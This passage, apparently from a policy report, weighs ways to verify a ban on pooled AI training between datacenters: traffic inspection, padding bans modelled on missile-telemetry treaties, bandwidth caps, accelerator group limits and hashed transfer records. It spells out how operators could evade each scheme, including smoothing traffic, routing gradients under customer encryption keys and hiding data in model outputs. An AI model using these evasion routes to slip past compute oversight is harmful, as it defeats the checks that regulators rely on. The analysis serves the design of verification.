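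Large sites also have disadvantages for the inspector. A 30 percent swing at a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is a problem for the electricity grid, so operators have a legitimate reason to smooth it with batteries or other storage. Storage that charges and discharges once per training step could hide the rhythm from a meter at the site's entrance without slowing the training. The inspector could place a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, since its power would follow the same rhythm. If the storage is inside the server racks, the meter has to go there too, and the inspector can no longer measure the whole site from one cable.

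## Whether a link rule could allow commercial traffic and bar pooled training

A use-based rule, which would forbid pooled training and leave commercial traffic alone, can work only if five things are true:

1. Pooled training and commercial traffic differ in some way that an inspector could observe.
2. Encryption leaves the difference visible.
3. The difference persists when developers change their training methods.
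4. The inspector's errors are rare enough, or cheap enough, for honest operators to accept.
5. The inspector finds a breach in time to do something about it.

### Visible differences and the missile-telemetry precedent

Conventional pooled training looks different from commercial traffic. In the 671-billion-parameter example, each site sends the other about 1 Tbps for months, and few commercial transfers match that combination of volume, direction and duration. Low-communication training is much harder to tell apart, because a set of weights sent between sites could also be a backup or a release.

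A conventional training run remains visible on an encrypted link unless the operator also pads the traffic to a constant rate or, probably, encrypts in the optical equipment. A rule could therefore forbid padding and still allow encryption. Arms control has a precedent for restricting concealment in this way.

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union listened to each other's transmissions, called telemetry, to estimate how much a missile could carry. An understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II, their 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let each side encrypt its telemetry but forbade "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever it impeded verification. The United States never ratified the treaty, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking this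 rule. The accusation was hard to settle because the United States had to argue that telemetry it couldn't read contained information it needed.

START I, signed in 1991, was stricter. Article X required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its flight tests. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and capsules that carried recordings back to the ground. After each test, the side that launched the missile also had to hand over tapes and the data needed to interpret them. The treaty allowed only limited exceptions, so neither side had to prove that a particular encrypted signal mattered for verification.

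A link rule can't copy START I's ban on encryption, because the traffic includes customers' data and model weights that others would like to steal. It could copy the treaty's form, though, with an outright ban on constant-rate padding on declared links. An inspector could detect a breach without decrypting anything, since the packet rate on a padded link hardly changes between day and night. Operators that encrypt in the optical equipment would have to let the inspector count bytes before the data reaches that equipment. Operators would lose some protection against outsiders who analyse their traffic, but they wouldn't lose capacity.

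Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define an operator's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that others could presume the refusal hides a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The inspector then wouldn't need to know what the padding concealed.

The comparison with missiles is limited, though, because a flight test is rare, has an obvious purpose, and produces telemetry that describes the missile directly. A ban on padding would give an inspector only the volume and timing of traffic, which operators may already have smoothed for commercial reasons.

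### New training methods

The condition about training methods is the weakest of the five. Each new version of DiLoCo has left less of a pattern on the link, and developers have become much better at compressing the data the sites exchange.

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart tried to estimate how far communication between training sites could fall. They assumed that sites could synchronize 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which together would cut communication 10,000-fold, though they warned that multiplying the two factors was imprecise. The compression figure came from CocktailSGD, a method that shrank gradients 117-fold, but only in fine-tuning.

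Rahman's training simulator originally used 16-fold compression. He raised the default to 150-fold after developers trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet with 146-fold compression and negligible loss of quality. If 150-fold compression also worked on 2-byte values in the 671-billion-parameter example, synchronization every 100 steps would need about 70 megabits per second instead of 10.7 Gbps. That is 1/15,000 of what conventional pooled training needs, and a great deal of commercial traffic runs at that rate.

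A legal definition of pooled training can still apply when training methods change, because it refers to what the sites compute, but an inspector's test that looks for a particular volume or rhythm of traffic would stop working. The inspector would have to collect new examples and retrain the test for each new method, and the method's developers would have no obligation to supply any.

### Errors and delays

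The number of false alarms operators will accept depends on what happens after an alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 links, a very accurate test produced about ten false alarms for one true one. If every alarm shut down a link, about ten honest operators would lose their backups and customer traffic. If an alarm only triggered a request for records, most of them could probably accept it.

Missed cases matter less if they are random. Scher and Thiergart argue that a filter screening a model's inputs and outputs can miss most of the queries involved in serious misuse and still catch one, because such misuse takes many queries. Plain DiLoCo with 100 local steps makes more than 80 exchanges a day, so an inspector with a 1 percent chance of recognising each exchange would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one within four days. But if the test can't recognise smoothed traffic at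 all, it will miss every exchange however long the inspector waits.

Whether an inspector acts in time depends on how long the run lasts. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense for a developer:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and AI spending. If they are high, a developer does better to wait and start later with better equipment. At today's rates, T is about 4.5 months. Rahman estimates that a strict international agreement would slow progress enough to raise T to about two years, which would give inspectors more time to find a run and employees more time to report it.

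A shorter run leaves inspectors much less time to act. Following up the eleven alarms in the earlier example took 220 person-days, or about a month for ten inspectors. By then, a 100-day run would be about a third complete. The inspectors could stop the rest, but the operator would keep the partly trained model, which fits on a hard drive, and could continue training it at one site.

### A ban enforced by metadata, or a cap on capacity

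The simplest use-based rule would ban pooled training and use traffic metadata to enforce the ban. The inspector would need a tap on every fiber between the sites and flow records made before the traffic enters a tunnel. The sizes of the operator's models and a list of its storage servers would also help. Commercial users could not pad their traffic and would face inspections after false alarms. The rule would probably catch conventional pooled training, so an operator that wanted to cheat would have to use low-communication methods, which the rule would be poor at catching.

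The ban would also forbid legitimate projects. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that distributed training could ease two of Europe's problems in building frontier AI, the shortage of power at any single site and the difficulty of getting governments to agree on a shared site. A European consortium might want the kind of run that the rule bars. The authority could license it, but the consortium's members could use the licensed run to hide a second, undeclared one over the same fiber.

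Enforcing a capacity cap takes much less information, because the inspector checks only the equipment at each end of the link, not the traffic. But to make low-communication training of the 671-billion-parameter model 100 times slower, assuming 4-bit values and 100 local steps, the cap would have to be about 27 megabits per second. That is less than half the average upload speed of a US household, which Rahman puts at 57 megabits per second. A single copy of the finished model would take more than four and a half days to cross the link. Operators would lose nearly all replication and every form of KV cache transfer.

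### Limits around small groups of accelerators

An authority could restrict the accelerators instead of the link. It could divide the accelerators at each site into small groups, let those in a group exchange data at full speed, and allow only a low-bandwidth connection out of each group. Storage servers would sit outside the groups, so they could copy backups between sites as fast as the fiber allows. Gradients would have to pass through a group's low-bandwidth connection to reach the fiber.

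Small groups of chips help because synchronization traffic doesn't shrink with the number of chips. A few dozen chips need very little bandwidth to serve text, but for pooled training they would need as much as an entire site.

The RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) proposed a version for the chips themselves, called Fixed Set. As Rahman describes it, chips would communicate at high bandwidth only within groups that an authority had approved in advance. He adds that current chips lack the mechanism and that operators can't add it later to chips without suitable firmware (built-in software). A training run on older chips would escape the restriction for as long as those chips last.

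Scher and Thiergart took up the idea but put the limit in the network equipment, which operators could fit to chips already in use. Their groups contain 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A physical switch would set the connection out of each group to either a very low speed or a normal one, and inspectors and security cameras would check its position. They worked out the low speed from Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters:

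- In conventional training, each group would send 131 gigabytes per second of gradients.
- For inference, the same group would take in at most 85 kilobytes per second of text, about 1.5 million times less.
- A low-communication run that used their combined 10,000-fold reduction would still need 13.1 megabytes per second.
- A limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction leaves room for the text and makes the low-communication run about 100 times slower.

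They describe this limit as an illustration. Under it, the model itself would take about 75 days to load, so they suggest opening the fast connection now and then, for example once every 48 hours. A group could also use the opening to send out a full set of weights, which would take 16 seconds at 400 Gbps. With one opening every 48 hours, two groups could synchronize about once per 28,000 steps, a far longer interval than the 2,000 steps tested in the original DiLoCo experiments. Hourly openings would allow an exchange every 580 steps, which DiLoCo can handle, so the schedule is as important as the speed limit.

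A limit on cables doesn't prevent groups from communicating by radio. Researchers have trained a 1-billion-parameter model over connections of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks signals. They are unsure how to accommodate services that send images and video. One option is to let certain groups handle such work under closer supervision.

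They rate the approach as highly feasible within two years. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because a government that left the agreement could restore the fast connections almost at once. The four-GPU experiment described earlier supports the basic distinction between inference and training traffic, but nobody seems to have tested such limits on a large site.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) proposes a much looser limit of 1 Gbps in each direction for each rack of 72 GPUs. It also hinders pooled training by having a router send each request to a randomly chosen rack and by preventing racks from contacting one another directly. The company claims that covertly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long as normal.

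The argument rests on memory. Lucid sizes the racks to serve a model of 6 trillion parameters and supposes that a cheating operator wants to train one of 60 trillion. Training requires about 480 terabytes of memory for weights and running averages, while a rack has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory. At least 16 racks would have to hold one copy between them, as a pipeline, and pass activations from rack to rack for every token. A message meant for the next stage would reach a rack that can use it only about one time in 16, because the router chooses at random. Lucid's formula for the slowdown is

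I = τ · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · β)

Here τ is the 12,000 tokens per second that an unrestricted rack could train on, S is the number of stages (16), b is the data per token at each boundary (about 32 kilobytes), f is the share of racks that can use a given message (1/16), and β is the speed limit (125 megabytes per second). The resulting slowdown is about 1,500-fold. If the operator compresses activations fourfold, it falls to about 370-fold, which Lucid treats as the minimum for this kind of run.

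A training run that normally takes 69 million GPU-hours would then need about 26 billion. Even with 720,000 GPUs, it would take about four years.

These figures deserve caution. Lucid says an AI research tool generated the appendix they come from. When Lucid published the design, nobody had built or attacked the system, though the company planned to test a prototype. Lucid is also developing the system, so it has an interest in a favorable estimate. The same appendix gives a lower figure of about 140 if the model is unusually narrow and its activations can shrink eightfold without harming it. Because the slowdown is inversely proportional to the speed limit, raising the limit to 10 Gbps would cut the 370 to 37.

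The result also depends on who assigns racks to routers. If the operator does, it can put all the racks that hold one stage behind one router. A random choice among them then does no harm, and the slowdown drops to between 90 and 220, or about 25 with compression. Lucid's remedy is to have an auditor assign the racks at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, a cheating operator would need 30 to 70 hours per rack to move its training data back into place through the narrow connections.

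Lucid's calculation applies only to models larger than the ones the racks serve. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 3 terabytes of memory for training, at Lucid's figure of 8 bytes per parameter, so every rack can hold a full copy and use any message. Reaching all of 100 racks through a random router would take about five times as many messages as direct addressing. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a low-communication run of this model would need 13.1 megabytes per second per group. Five times that is about 66, roughly half of what Lucid's limit allows. On these assumptions, the limit would not prevent such runs from spreading efficiently across many racks, although Lucid Computing says it would.

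Commercial users would lose a good deal under Lucid's design. Each rack would run only inference, so developers could no longer fine-tune models, install software or debug interactively there. Tools such as web search would have to run elsewhere. Because routing is random, a follow-up question may go to a rack that did not process the earlier conversation, so each request must include the whole text and the chips must process it again. KV cache transfers would also stop, because they need far more than the 1 Gbps limit. In Moonshot's case study, 32 GPUs sent 13 Gbps of cache, which would be about 29 Gbps for a 72-GPU rack.

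RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* finds a similar drawback in datacenters built to protect models from theft, whose limited connectivity and fixed software restrict general use. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Group limits would also hinder scientific work that runs on GPUs, although Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move some non-AI work to ordinary processors.

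Group limits also stop large training runs inside one site, since no frontier run fits on 72 or 128 GPUs. They suit an agreement that bans such runs altogether. If a rule lets every site train up to a size limit, the authority has to exempt the chips that operators declare for training, and two sites could pool their exempt chips over the fiber. Group limits would then only keep the inference chips at both sites out of the run.

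Widening the boundary to cover a whole permitted site would not help, because the site's total allowance would be large enough for pooled training. Lucid's limit works out to about 14 megabits per second per GPU, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would be allowed about 1.4 Tbps, more than the 1.07 Tbps that conventional pooled training of the 671-billion-parameter model needs.

### Declared transfers and random checks

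Another approach lets operators send any traffic they can explain later. The operator declares each transfer and its purpose, and the inspector checks a random sample against the hashes that a recording device has stored. This extends the proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, who designed their device for answers that language models send to outside customers.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that the operator has misreported, not on the volume of traffic. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks find 0.1 percent misreporting with 96 percent confidence. The low-communication run in the earlier sampling example takes up about that share of a full 10 Tbps link with 2-byte values. With 4-bit values, its share falls to 0.027 percent, and the same 3,200 checks would find it only 58 percent of the time. The inspector would need about 11,000 checks for 95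 percent confidence.

A matching hash doesn't show whether a set of weights was a backup, as the operator declared, or part of an exchange between sites. Cankaya and colleagues leave that question to the separate facility, which would repeat some of the operator's computations and should be able to expose a false backup. If site A claims to train alone, repeating its declared steps should reproduce its weights, but won't if they contain updates from site B.

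Lucid Computing lists the drawbacks of such repetition, partly to make the case for its own design. Identical computations on GPUs can give slightly different results, and developers may have to redesign their models and software to remove that variation. Both sides must also trust the facility with model weights and users' data.

The checks could leak private data if the operator hashed very short messages. A language model's vocabulary has roughly 200,000 tokens, so an inspector who received the hash of a single token could hash every token in the vocabulary and find the match. The team therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

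Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a site with 100,000 GPUs serving text would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would cost about €22.5 million in hard drives. A full 10 Tbps link carries about 31 times as much data in a year, which would cost about €700 million to store at the same price. Keeping only the last 30 days of traffic would cost about €58 million, or less if the operator could refer to the original files instead of storing a second copy.

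Customers' own encryption is a harder problem. Many businesses encrypt their files before giving them to a cloud company and keep the keys. The cloud company can store such a file, send it to another site and reproduce it on demand with a matching hash, but nobody without the key can tell whether it contains payroll records or gradients. An operator could route synchronization traffic through a customer account it secretly controls without the random checks detecting it.

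The authority could require customers to give up their keys, but many would refuse, and some may have legal duties that prevent it. It could exempt their traffic, but then operators could hide training traffic in it. It could also limit how much unreadable data may cross the link, but the limit would have to be a few Gbps at most to exclude low-communication training. A better option may be to keep customers' files on storage servers with no connection to the accelerators, and to put the recording device around the accelerators only. This would protect ordinary cloud storage, but it wouldn't help customers who process their own encrypted data on rented accelerators.

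Even traffic that looks legitimate can carry hidden data. When a language model picks its next word partly at random, an operator can steer the choice to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs all serving text at full speed. At that rate, a 4-bit exchange of the 671-billion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. With 150-fold compression instead, it would take about 30 minutes, fast enough for low-communication training. But the GPUs can't train while they produce the text, so an operator would give up much of the computing power it wanted to pool.

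The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What the inspector must know | What commerce loses | How an operator could still pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban enforced by metadata | Traffic on every fiber, flow records, model sizes, which machines store data | Padding, time spent on false alarms, legitimate pooled projects | Smoothed low-communication training |
| Capacity cap | The equipment at both ends of the link | Nearly all replication and all KV cache transfer | Undeclared cables or very rare exchanges |
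| Limits around small groups | Where every accelerator is and what connects to it | KV cache transfer between groups, large training runs, and under Lucid's design most flexible use of the chips | Models small enough to fit in one group, chips exempted for training |
| Declared transfers with hashed records | The declared purpose of each transfer, and that no other cable leaves the site | Storage for records, privacy of customers' encrypted data | Traffic under a customer's key, data hidden in model outputs |

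### Accelerators that nobody has declared

All four designs assume that the authority knows where the accelerators are. They would miss the kind of run that Rahman simulated, in which every location stays below the registration threshold of 16 H100s. He estimates that an operator could pass the proposed international agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations with $1.6 million of hardware, and California's threshold of 10^26 with $3.8 billion.

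The estimate multiplies the number of operations the chips perform by several efficiency factors. One accounts for the copies drifting apart between exchanges, another for compression, and a third for averaging many copies trained on different data. The third usually causes the largest loss, leaving between 15 and 90 percent of the work useful. Small locations also have little memory, so the operator has to train a small model on far more text than suits its size.

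An operator that passed a legal threshold in this way would get a weaker model than that number of operations would normally produce. In the $3.8 billion example, Rahman estimates that the result would be as good as a well-proportioned run of roughly 2×10^25 operations at a single site, which is a fifth of the nominal figure but still above the EU's threshold.

He also calculated that a run of 10^25 operations would cost $12.9 million with 1 Gbps connections, $30.7 million at 100 Mbps, $118.6 million at 30 Mbps, and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. A bandwidth limit therefore becomes a serious obstacle only at speeds below an ordinary home connection. Lucid's racks would each have 1 Gbps, so for models that fit in a rack, the company's design depends much more on the random router and the inspections than on the speed limit.

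Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, and his largest scenarios apply them to hundreds of times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind that he cites, used 4.8×10^23 operations, about a twentieth of 10^25. He also assumes that the operator has enough text and would train for up to two years. The finding that such runs can cross the lower thresholds seems fairly secure, but the costs at 10^26 are much less certain.

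Rahman doesn't recommend bandwidth caps or internet traffic monitoring against such an operator, because each location could operate on less than 40 megabits per second and disguise its traffic without slowing training. He prefers a registry of chips that can verify their own location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and a second registration threshold based on memory. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory would have to register, even if its computing power was below the existing threshold. He estimates that this would force an operator to run about five times as many locations for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half.

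A registry would also strengthen any link rule, because the inspector would know which accelerators each fiber connects. Chips that report their location could make compliance easier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how owners could use such reports to show that their chips haven't gone to buyers barred by export controls. Older chips without the feature would not be covered, and Rahman notes that newer methods can combine different kinds of hardware in one run, so an operator could add unregistered chips to registered ones.
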